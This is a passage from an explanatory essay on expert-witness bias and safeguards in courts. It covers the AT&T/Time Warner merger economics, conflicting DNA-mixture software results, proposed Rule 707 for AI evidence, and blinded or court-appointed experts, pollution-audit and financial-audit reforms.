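This works well when the fault is in something the expert had to disclose. In a case about oil refiners, the government's economist based his entire simulation on one pricing document from the company being sold. The document was a first draft that its writers had produced in less than a day without looking at any data, and the company had never used it to make a decision. The simulation also implied that certain events should already have been happening, but they were not. In a case about tax-preparation software, the defence's economist relied on a survey that showed customers no prices for several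 of the alternatives, and the judge disregarded her testimony.

Inconsistent assumptions are also worth attacking. If the sellers' expert in the cartel example assumes that the cartel had no effect on prices abroad, but assumed the opposite in an earlier case, a lawyer can ask him why. But an error matters to the judge only if correcting it would change the answer. In the coal case, the companies attacked the profit margins in the government's calculation without showing that different margins would change the outcome, and the judge treated the dispute as academic.

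Cross-examination is much worse at finding undisclosed analyses. Federal procedure protects an expert's draft reports and most of her communications with the lawyers from disclosure. It usually also protects the work of experts whom a party consulted but does not call. If the buyer commissions ten economists and calls only the one with the highest estimate, the sellers' lawyer normally cannot question the other nine. The lawyer can ask the testifying economist about assumptions that the buyer's lawyers supplied and she relied on, because those are not protected. Drift in her judgement is also hard to expose.

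Experts who work with AI chatbots may leave a record of what they tried. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), a law firm's article, describes a lawsuit over a fatal explosion at a factory in Houston. An engineer hired by the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT extensively for his report. The opposing lawyer found a trace of this in 14,000 pages of documents that arrived the day before the engineer's deposition (pretrial questioning under oath). During the deposition, the engineer's side produced about 350 pages of chat history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later assigned 3M 30 percent of the fault, though nobody can tell how much the chats influenced that decision.

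No court had ordered 3M's side to hand over those chats, and courts have not settled whether experts must hand over such material. In another case, against Shell, a federal magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to produce its expert's prompts because they were part of her method. That order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

### AI output without an expert

An expert who relies on an AI system has to satisfy Rule 702 and answer questions about the system. But a party might present the output through someone who only operated the software. In an example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin argues that no federal rule squarely prevents this.

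Furman's committee drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Critics thought the term was too broad. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, one lawyers' association feared it would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts they would need. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and other commenters considered such evidence a present problem, especially in criminal cases.

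In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only AI and to require, in ordinary cases, an expert who can explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system and whether the opposing party can get access to it. They should also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. These checks would partly substitute for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system.

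The committee did not release the revised draft for public comment, and in June its parent committee sent the matter back for more study. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), specialists at an October meeting struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving toward shelving the project. As of December 2026, Rule 707 was therefore still a proposal with no legal force.

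## Three disputes in which rival models met

The AT&T and Time Warner merger case, a drug case in California and a murder case in New York each involved rival models. The public record is detailed enough to trace each disagreement to particular design choices. The companies' experts in the merger case could rerun the government's model with their own numbers, but the defence in the murder case never obtained the program that linked the defendant to the victim.

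### AT&T and Time Warner

In October 2016, AT&T announced a $108 billion deal to buy Time Warner. AT&T sold television subscriptions, including the satellite service DirecTV. Time Warner owned Turner Broadcasting, which licensed channels such as CNN and TNT to AT&T and to its rivals. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger, arguing that Turner would charge those rivals more once AT&T owned it. Judge Richard Leon ruled for the companies in June 2018, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision in *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc., et al* (2019).

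The government's economist, Carl Shapiro, based his model on the mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory. If Turner and a distributor don't agree on a fee, the distributor loses Turner's channels, which the industry calls a blackout. Turner then loses fees and advertising revenue, and the distributor loses subscribers. According to the theory, the side that would lose less gets a better price. Owning DirecTV would reduce Turner's loss, because some of the distributor's customers would switch to DirecTV and the merged company would profit from them.

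A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this raises the fee. Suppose Turner's channels are worth 60 million dollars a month to a rival distributor, before the fee, and bring Turner 20 million in advertising. At a monthly fee of *F*, the distributor gains 60 − *F* and Turner gains *F* + 20. Two equally strong negotiators split the total gain equally, so 60 − *F* = *F* + 20, and the fee is 20 million.

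After the merger, a blackout would also bring the merged company a profit *B* from customers who switch. Turner's gain from a deal is now only *F* + 20 − *B*, and the equal split gives

*F* = 20 + *B*/2, where *B* = *N* × *s* × *d* × *m*.

Here *N* is the number of the rival's subscribers, *s* the share who would leave in a blackout, *d* the share of those who would move to AT&T, and *m* AT&T's monthly profit on each subscriber it gains. If the rival has 10 million subscribers, 10 percent would leave, 30 percent of those would move to AT&T, and AT&T would earn 40 dollars a month on each, then *B* is 12 million dollars. The fee rises from 20 million to 26 million dollars, even though no blackout has taken place.

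The merger also had a benefit. Before it, Turner added a profit margin when it licensed channels to AT&T, and AT&T added its own when it sold them to viewers. A merged company has no reason to charge itself the first margin, so it can lower its prices. Whether viewers gain or lose overall depends on which effect is larger.

Shapiro predicted that rivals would pay $587 million a year more for Turner's channels and that AT&T would save $352 million. He estimated separately how much of each change the companies would pass on to subscribers, which gave a net cost to consumers of $286 million a year at 2016 levels, with increases later.

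The companies' experts attacked almost every part of this calculation.

| Part of the model | The companies' objection |
|---|---|
| Share of subscribers lost in a blackout | It came from a consultant's report for the cable company Charter, and Shapiro didn't know that the figure had later changed |
| Share of those moving to AT&T | Shapiro had no reliable method for calculating it |
| Profit margins | More recent figures turned the predicted harm into a benefit |
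| Timing | The model ignored long-term contracts that would limit Turner's fees until about 2021 |
| What happens if talks fail | The model assumed a blackout, although Turner had offered arbitration |

The objection about margins comes from Carlton, Israel and Shampine (2019), in *Lessons from AT&T/Time Warner*. AT&T and Time Warner had retained all three economists, and Dennis Carlton testified for the companies. They write that small changes in the inputs were enough to reverse the result. The published totals allow a rough check. If rivals passed on the whole $587 million and nothing else changed, the fee increase would have to shrink by 286 ÷ 587, or 49 percent, to eliminate the net harm. In the simple formula, lowering *s*, *d* and *m* by a fifth each has about that effect, since 0.8³ is 0.51. Moderate corrections to all three inputs could therefore reverse the result, but a small change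 to one could not. The full model may have been more sensitive, because margins affected other parts of it too.

Carlton also studied how channel prices changed when other distributors and programmers merged or separated, including Comcast's merger with NBCUniversal in 2011. Most of his results showed no statistically significant effect, and many showed a fall in prices. The government had no comparable study. It cited an unpublished analysis by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that found some price increases after an earlier merger, but Carlton and colleagues say neither side in the case had access to its details.

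Shapiro objected that Carlton had compared different types of merger. Carlton's failure to find a statistically significant price increase also rules one out only if his estimate was precise enough to have detected it. And the Comcast merger had gone ahead under conditions that let distributors take a price dispute to arbitration and keep the channels in the meantime. If those conditions held prices down, Carlton's study was good evidence about AT&T's merger, where Turner had made a similar offer, but weaker evidence that Shapiro's theory of bargaining was wrong.

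Turner had made its offer to about 1,000 distributors a week after the government sued. Under the offer, for seven years, a distributor that could not agree on a fee could ask for arbitration, in which each side names a final price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Turner's channels would stay on the air until the arbitrator chose. The formula above assumes that the alternative to a deal is a blackout, so it no longer applies if the distributor can prevent one. Fees might still rise, depending on what arbitrators decide, but Shapiro's model could not predict by how much. He acknowledged that including the offer would require "a completely different model", which he had not built.

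Judge Leon found that the government had not shown that Turner's bargaining position would materially improve. He relied on Carlton's study and on executives who testified that a programmer's owner had made no difference in past negotiations. He discounted testimony from rival distributors partly because they had an interest in the outcome, but he did not apply that objection to the Time Warner executives. The D.C. Circuit accepted the difference in treatment because the executives had described their own experience, while the rivals had mostly speculated about the future.

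DirecTV, which AT&T owned by 2018, had also once made the government's argument. In 2010, as a competitor worried about the Comcast merger, it told the FCC that a standard economic model predicted significantly higher prices for rival distributors. In 2018 AT&T opposed a similar prediction about its own merger. Judge Leon gave DirecTV's old statements little weight because it had made them as an interested competitor and the market had since changed. Both reasons are fair, but AT&T had just as much of an interest in what it argued in 2018.

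On appeal, the government argued that the judge had misunderstood bargaining theory. He had stressed that Turner would never accept the losses from a long blackout. Time Warner's chief executive had compared the merger's effect to being hit by a 950-pound weight instead of a 1,000-pound one. But at the old fee, a blackout in the example would cost Turner $40 million a month before the merger and $28 million after it. Turner would want to avoid either loss, and the fee still rises by $6 million. The economist William Rogerson and others filed a brief supporting the government's appeal, while 37 economists, antitrust scholars and former officials supported the companies.

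The appeals court said this argument was concerning and conceded that some of the judge's remarks, read alone, seemed to address the wrong question. It upheld his ruling because he had also found that the merger would change Turner's losses only slightly. An appeals court overturns a trial judge's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong, and where the evidence supports two views, it must accept the one the trial judge chose. The decision therefore does not show that the companies' economics was better.

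The assumption that mattered most on appeal was what would happen if talks failed. The appeals court thought that Turner's offer made the government's economic objections "largely irrelevant" for at least seven years, although Judge Leon had treated it as only an additional reason to reject the case. The companies' experts could inspect Shapiro's assumption, question him about it under oath and recalculate his results. The government could examine Carlton's study too, but that did not help once Turner had changed the facts after the lawsuit began and the government's own model was out of date.

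### DNA on a drug package

Forensic laboratories identify people by examining about twenty places in their DNA, called loci. At each locus a person has one or two variants, which appear as peaks on a chart. If two people have handled an object, their peaks overlap, and if one left only a few cells, some of that person's peaks may be missing or hard to tell from noise.

Programs for such mixtures calculate how well different combinations of people would explain the peaks. The two most widely used in the United States are STRmix, from the New Zealand research institute ESR, and TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics. Both produce a likelihood ratio, which *When algorithms testify* describes as a comparison of two explanations:

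probability of the DNA profile if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the DNA profile if someone else did instead.

A ratio of 100 means that the profile is 100 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 100 to 1. A ratio below 1 counts in his favour.

In a federal case in California, a man accused of possessing drugs asked for DNA tests on two packages. The rival programs STRmix and TrueAllele both analysed DNA from one of them, and both results favoured him (Thompson, 2023, *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*). STRmix calculated that the profile was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed to it than if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

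That difference could matter a great deal to a court. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 that the man had left DNA on the package. STRmix's figure would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, so it would still be likely that he had. TrueAllele's lower figure would put them at 12,000 to 1 against.

Small disagreements at each locus can produce a gap this large because the programs, roughly speaking, multiply the ratios from all the loci. If two programs differ by a factor of only 1.7 at each of 21 loci, their final answers differ by a factor of almost 70,000, which is more than the factor of 50,000 between 24 and 1.2 million. Thompson traced the gap locus by locus to differences in the statistical models, the estimated share of DNA from each person, and the minimum height for a peak to count, and to a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci.

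The developers of both programs replied that the main cause was the threshold, the minimum height a peak must reach to be counted. A high threshold discards some real peaks, while a low one lets in noise that can look like someone's DNA. The laboratory applied its usual threshold of 40 relative fluorescence units (rfu) before running STRmix, which left 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele has no such threshold and is designed to model the noise instead. It used 210 peaks, ten at each of 21 loci.

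Both developers tested their explanation by running STRmix again. Mark Perlin, who represents Cybergenetics, tried thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu with Butt and Wilson in *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (2024). The STRmix group's letter, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), reports a run at 25 rfu and others that assumed three contributors instead of two.

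| Analysis | How many times more probable the profile is if the defendant did not contribute |
|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu, two people (Perlin and colleagues) | 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 rfu, two people (reported in the case) | 24 |
| STRmix, 25 rfu, two people (STRmix group) | 125,000 |
| STRmix, 20 rfu, two people (Perlin and colleagues) | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu, two people (Perlin and colleagues) | 4.8 million |
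| STRmix, 25 rfu, three people (STRmix group) | 20 |
| STRmix, 10 rfu, three people (STRmix group) | 4 |
| TrueAllele, no threshold, two people (reported in the case) | 1.2 million to 16.7 million |

These runs are good evidence that the threshold caused most of the gap. With more of the same data, STRmix gave an answer close to TrueAllele's. Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data gives more information, but in their own figures, going from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and made the result about six times weaker. The STRmix group points out that a changed ratio can't show whether the added peaks were real DNA or noise. For the same reason, the agreement between the programs at 10 rfu doesn't prove that either is right. Both developers sell their software, so it suits them both to attribute the gap to the input rather than to either program.

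The assumed number of contributors had an equally large effect. The STRmix group saw no sign of a third person, even at 10 rfu, but could not rule one out. One way to handle this doubt is to average the two ratios, weighting each by its probability:

ratio = 0.000008 × probability of two people + 0.05 × probability of three.

The first number is the result for two people at 25 rfu, written as an ordinary likelihood ratio, and the second is the result for three. The group expected the average to stay close to the first because two people were much more probable than three. It stays close only if a third person is extremely improbable. A 1 percent chance of a third person weakens the evidence from a likelihood ratio of 125,000 to about 2,000.

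Thompson recommended that laboratories repeat such analyses with different thresholds and report any large differences. He had advised the prosecution in this case, which wanted the court to exclude the DNA evidence. The STRmix group strongly disagreed, arguing that two thresholds, two numbers of contributors and three ways of stating each result would give a court 12 figures, and that parties would then shop for the one they liked. Showing the court only the figure of 24 prevents this, but the court then cannot know that a lower threshold would have made the figure thousands of times larger.

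Unlike an estimate of a merger's effect on prices, DNA software can be tested against known answers, because a laboratory can mix DNA from known people. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, describes a study in which 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and found consistent performance. Perlin and colleagues count eight peer-reviewed validation studies of TrueAllele, and Perlin is an author of seven. That doesn't make the studies wrong, but most of the published support for TrueAllele comes from its developer.

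*A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared the two programs on 48 mock samples. They agreed about 91 percent of the time on whether the evidence supported a person's contribution, did not support it or was inconclusive. By that standard they also agreed about the drug package, so two programs can have a high rate of agreement and still produce very different figures. A court would learn more from testing each program, as Thompson advises, on known samples that closely resemble the evidence in the case.

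The threshold therefore affected how strongly the DNA favoured the defendant, but not whether it did. The laboratory had set the threshold long before this case, when validating its equipment, so nobody chose it for its effect. Specialists on both sides could inspect it and run STRmix with other values. No judge ruled on which figure was better, because the case ended in a plea agreement. According to Perlin and colleagues, the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence.

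### The Hillary case

In *People v. Hillary*, the two programs gave conflicting results on whether the evidence implicated the defendant at all. Someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York, in October 2011, and police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother. The laboratory excluded Hillary as a source of the DNA samples from the apartment wherever it could make a comparison, but one sample, from under the boy's fingernails, contained too little of a second person's DNA to include or exclude anyone.

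According to the trial judge's ruling on the evidence, *Decision & Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016), the state police sent the fingernail data to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele's results were inconclusive. A prosecutor later emailed John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, saying that the profile appeared to be a mixture of two people and that the second person's DNA was consistent with the defendant's. He asked whether Buckleton could attach a statistical weight to the match. The prosecution had thus looked for a second program after the first produced no usable result, and had told the new expert what it expected.

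STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* gives the reported likelihood ratio as 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000. At the state police laboratory's threshold of 50 rfu, Buckleton found eleven variants that matched Hillary, and every variant detected could have come from the two people.

Perlin (2016), in *STRmix v. Buckleton*, objected that below that threshold, between 30 and 50 rfu, there were peaks that did not come from Hillary. Perlin's later talk, *Fighting for DNA Justice* (2016), presents STRmix calculations at several thresholds. With ESR's choice of peaks, the ratio was 250 at 60 rfu, 15.5 million at 50 and zero at 40 or below. A ratio of zero rules Hillary out. These figures don't match the one ESR finally reported, which came from a newer version of the program.

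Perlin sells the rival program, and his conclusions went further than his evidence. He wrote that STRmix, run properly, proved that Hillary's DNA was not present, but his own program, TrueAllele, had not shown that. In an email that the STRmix group quotes, Perlin said that his program found no statistical support for a match, but he accepted that Hillary might have contributed a small amount. The calculations in his talk still raise a serious question about the 526,000, since a reader would trust it much less after learning that a slightly lower threshold might reverse it. At the hearing, a defence lawyer asked Buckleton whether he had been curious about the result at 30 rfu. Buckleton said he was, but Perlin reports that the court never received that result.

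The STRmix side says that 50 rfu was the laboratory's own validated threshold. If so, Buckleton did not pick it to help the prosecution. But a threshold that suits a laboratory's ordinary work may not suit a mixture in which one person left about a hundredth of the DNA. Perlin argued that published tests of STRmix had used a threshold of 30 rfu and had not covered mixtures more uneven than 25 to 1.

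The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had never tested the program on its own samples. He did not decide between the thresholds. He found that scientists generally accepted STRmix, which is the test New York courts apply to a method. Because the laboratory had no such tests, Buckleton had taken some of the program's settings from other laboratories and from his own experience. He set one of them, the rate at which stray DNA enters a sample, to zero, and a higher value would have helped Hillary. He told the court that testing in the laboratory itself was best practice and that he had used the next best option.

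The judge also excluded a simpler match statistic of 39 million, which Buckleton had calculated at the prosecution's request. Buckleton, the prosecution's own expert, testified that the statistic was unfair to the defendant because it ignored Hillary's DNA variants that were missing from the sample. The prosecution asked the judge to reconsider, complaining that it had been unable to present its evidence on the laboratory's testing. The judge found no support for this complaint in the record, according to *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016). Hillary was acquitted that September.

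The exclusion of STRmix's result therefore depended on settings borrowed from other laboratories, which the defence could challenge because Buckleton disclosed them. The defence could not test the program itself. It had asked for a copy, but ESR required the defence's experts to sign confidentiality agreements first. The Legal Aid Society, which represented Hillary, says that its expert was willing to sign, while ESR says that the defence never returned the documents. The dispute over access was still unresolved eleven days later, when it was no longer relevant to the case.

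## Safeguards tried in courts, auditing and research

In the Hillary case, the prosecution chose its own expert and told him what it expected him to find. A court can avoid both problems by appointing the expert itself. American federal courts have had a written rule for this since 1975, but judges seldom use it. Courts, regulators and scientists have tried other safeguards, but most block only some of the four channels: choosing the evaluator, choosing the design, choosing what to report, and drift in the evaluator's judgement.

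### Experts whom the court appoints

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*, a federal judge may ask both sides for nominations and appoint an expert they agree on, or choose someone else. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert in shares the judge sets, and they can still call their own experts, according to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. The appointed expert reports her findings to both sides, and either side may question her under oath.

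When the court appoints the expert instead of letting the parties choose, she has no client to please, which removes most of the reason for her findings to drift toward one side's position. Neither side can hide her results. But the parties still supply most of the data, so they have some influence over the design of her analysis.

In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed federal trial judges and interviewed some of them to find out why courts so rarely appoint their own experts. About a fifth of respondents had ever appointed one. Many saw it as an exceptional step in a system that expects the parties to bring the evidence. Some realised only shortly before trial that they needed help, and finding and paying a suitable person was often difficult. Judges who had appointed experts said the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's advice.

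An expert with that much influence can do a lot of damage if she is wrong. The law professor Christopher Robertson considers this concern legitimate in *Blind expertise*. In the red-card study, where no team had a client, nine of the 29 teams still found no significant effect. A court that appointed one team at random would have had a 31 percent chance of hearing the minority view, and it would have had no sign that most teams disagreed.

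Two opposing experts create a different false impression. Robertson points out that the judge hears one expert on each side however lopsided opinion in the field is, which exaggerates support for the minority view. A panel helps with both problems. If the court appointed five of the 29 teams at random, the minority view would prevail on the panel about 16 percent of the time, and the judge would usually see that the teams disagreed. Panels cost more, so they make sense mainly where many cases depend on the same question. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, describes two types of independent panel that judges used in the lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

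According to Peruzzi, Posner, who generally defends competition between the parties, has also argued for using court-appointed experts more often in technical fields such as competition law.

### Opposing experts who testify together

In concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", opposing experts testify at the same time, answer the judge's questions and respond to each other directly. In a 2018 article in the magazine Antitrust, Lisa Wood, a lawyer who describes herself as an enthusiast for the practice, traces its spread from Australia to other countries. Canada's federal courts adopted rules for it in 2010, and several American judges have tried it since a 2003 trial about the census.

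Judge Jack Zouhary, in Ohio, used joint questioning of opposing experts to decide whether plaintiffs could sue as a group. He set aside a full day and sent the lawyers his questions in advance. He planned to ask one side's expert about the other side's criticisms, then let the critics reply. In an ordinary trial, a judge may hear the two sides' answers to a technical question days apart.

Ian Binnie, then a judge of Canada's Supreme Court, recommended concurrent evidence because experts should exaggerate less when a colleague beside them can object at once. In the cartel case, the judge could ask both economists whether raw materials had become more expensive. The buyer's expert would then have to defend her assumption that *m* = 0 in front of someone who had studied the sellers' costs. Concurrent evidence is therefore most useful against weak design choices, and it may restrain drift, but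 the court still does not hear from the other nine economists the buyer consulted.

Most of the support for the method comes from judges and lawyers who liked it. Wood read the transcripts of two sessions that lasted two or three days and thought the sessions exposed weak opinions better than cross-examination does. But a transcript can't show that the judge reached the right answer. Wood concedes that not every expert can handle two days of debate and that not every judge has the resources to run one. Some American judges avoid the method in front of juries, who might give the judge's questions too much weight.

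In a laboratory experiment, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009, *Competition in the Courtroom*) found that hearing competing experts was not enough to make unsophisticated people decide as well as sophisticated ones. Concurrent evidence may have the same weakness if the judge doesn't understand the subject well enough to ask the right questions.

### A duty to the court

In England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them, and Australian courts impose a similar duty. English experts must confirm in their reports that they understand this duty and must state the substance of their instructions, so a judge can see some of what the lawyers asked for. English judges can also limit shopping for a favourable expert. A party that wants to replace its expert often needs the court's permission, and the judge can require it to hand over the first expert's report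 as a condition.

The duty is meant to prevent drift, and the rule about replacements restricts selective reporting, but the party still chooses and pays the expert. Both experts in the truck case owed this duty to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which still found that their clients' interests had clearly influenced them. One case can't show how much the duty helped. But a formal duty works best on experts who know they are slanting their reports, and experts with adversarial allegiance often don't know.

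### Experts who do not know who hired them

In asbestos lawsuits, radiologists working for the plaintiffs found abnormalities in 95.9 percent of cases, while a panel called "independent" but working for defence lawyers found them in 4.5 percent (cited in Robertson and Yokum, 2012, *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*). Neither figure shows what radiologists would have found if they hadn't known which side had hired them.

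Robertson has proposed that lawyers find expert witnesses through an intermediary. The lawyer tells the intermediary what qualifications the expert should have and provides a file on the case. The intermediary finds a specialist who is willing to testify for either side and passes on the file without naming the client. The specialist writes an opinion, and the lawyer then decides whether to use it. *Blinded Experts*, a guide for lawyers from the Civil Jury Project based on Robertson's research, says that the intermediary would also certify that the lawyer had consulted only one such expert.

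This procedure stops the lawyer from choosing a particular expert and keeps the expert from drifting toward the client until the opinion is in writing. It also makes a favourable opinion more informative. Suppose a doctor is on trial for negligence. If he was negligent, 80 percent of specialists would say so, and if he was not, 20 percent would say so by mistake. One blinded opinion against him is then four times as likely if he was negligent as if he was not. A lawyer who can consult ten specialists separately will find at least one who calls him negligent almost every time if he was, and 89 percent of the time if he was not (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so that expert's opinion gives the jury almost no evidence either way.

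The lawyer still decides what goes into the file, and can leave out an awkward document or reveal the client through the wording. If the blinded opinion is unfavourable, the lawyer can withhold it and hire another expert without blinding, and the opponent will usually never know. Blinding also suits some tasks better than others. A radiologist can read an X-ray without knowing who sent it, but an economist who spends months with the sellers' records will probably guess that she works for the sellers.

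Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts, and randomly varied whether one of them was blinded. With two ordinary experts, 46 percent of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert for the patient doubled the odds of that verdict, which works out to about 63 percent of jurors, and a blinded expert for the doctor halved them, which works out to about 30 percent. The blinded expert also changed the damages by more than $100,000.

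The experiment measured how much jurors trusted blinded experts. It could not test whether blinded experts are right more often than partisan ones, as they should be in practice, because actors played the experts. Robertson and Yokum had written negligent care into the case, so a blinded expert for the defence moved jurors away from the right answer. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports later experiments in which juries discussing a civil case also considered blinded experts more credible. In a criminal case, blinding helped the defence but not the prosecution.

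Robertson's *The problem of biased experts, and blinding as a solution* discusses what the law professor Jonah Gelbach calls "expert mining". Gelbach has considered two other remedies for it. One is to make each party reveal how many experts it consulted. In the cartel example, a judge who knew that 16.2 was the highest of ten independent estimates could subtract the expected gain of about 6.2 to get 10. But the judge would also need to know how much the estimates varied and whether they were independent. The other remedy is to exclude every opinion after the first. That stops a party from choosing among results, but it makes the choice of the first expert more important.

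### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run a trial in which judges randomly assigned experts to real lawsuits and then checked the answers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment on pollution audits, conducted over two years with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

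Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The scheme already limited audit firms to three consecutive years with the same factory and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

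The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
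- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of the remaining factories, which still chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors had reported that 93 percent of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had put 73 percent of their readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, just low enough to pass, while few of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors had fabricated data, so the problem was closer to fraud than to drift.

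| Result near the end of the second year | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average audit reading minus repeat measurement, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

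False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new arrangement than at one under the old. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the change.

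Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. This estimate is less certain than the change in reporting. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and a few very dirty factories in the comparison group affect it strongly. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

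The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Gujarat's regulator seldom ordered severe penalties for small violations but often cut off the electricity of factories whose pollution was many times the limit. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed factories' behaviour where they expected the regulator to act on the reports.

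It is much harder to tell which part of the arrangement worked, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. They had too few factories (473) to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Auditors would also still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose them for it.

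Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time, at the beginning of the second year. Reported pollution under the new arrangement then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while the comparison group showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers had not randomly assigned when or where it started, so something else that changed at that time could also have contributed.

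A regulator who adopts only the central fund, or only random assignment, therefore can't count on getting the same result as Gujarat. The experiment also depended on being able to repeat a measurement within days, and a judge can't check a cartel overcharge that way. Even in Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters for the visit. Two years may have been too short for factories to start bribing the engineers. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the arrangement cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

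### Financial auditors after Enron

Companies in the United States also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Enron, an energy company, hid debts and overstated its profits for years before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

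Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. A committee of the company's board, instead of its managers, must hire the auditor, and the partner in charge of the audit must hand over to another after five years. The act also created a non-profit board that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

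These rules reduce the incentives for drift because they remove some of the additional business an auditor could lose. They also give managers less control over the choice of auditor. Inspectors review a sample of audits, which discourages careless work, but they mostly examine the auditor's files rather than repeating the whole audit. The company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely as long as the partner changes. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to change audit firms at regular intervals. Congress did not adopt this, and the researchers knew of no reform in any audit market that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

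The effects of the American rules are hard to measure because the rules all arrived within a short time, after a scandal that had made everyone more careful. Credit ratings offer an indirect test of whether it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The study did not assign companies at random, but since both agencies rated the same ones, differences between companies can't easily explain the pattern.

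### Registered plans, shared data and joint protocols

A party could take ten honest measurements and report only the best, which repeat measurements would not have stopped. Medical researchers try to prevent this through advance registration. Before they see the results, they file a dated plan that states what they will measure and how they will analyse it. A reader can then ignore any analysis that isn't in the plan. In the earlier example of ten analyses with no real effect, this lowers the chance of a false positive from 40 to 5 percent. Registration works only if the register also shows abandoned studies, because otherwise a company could register ten trials and publish one.

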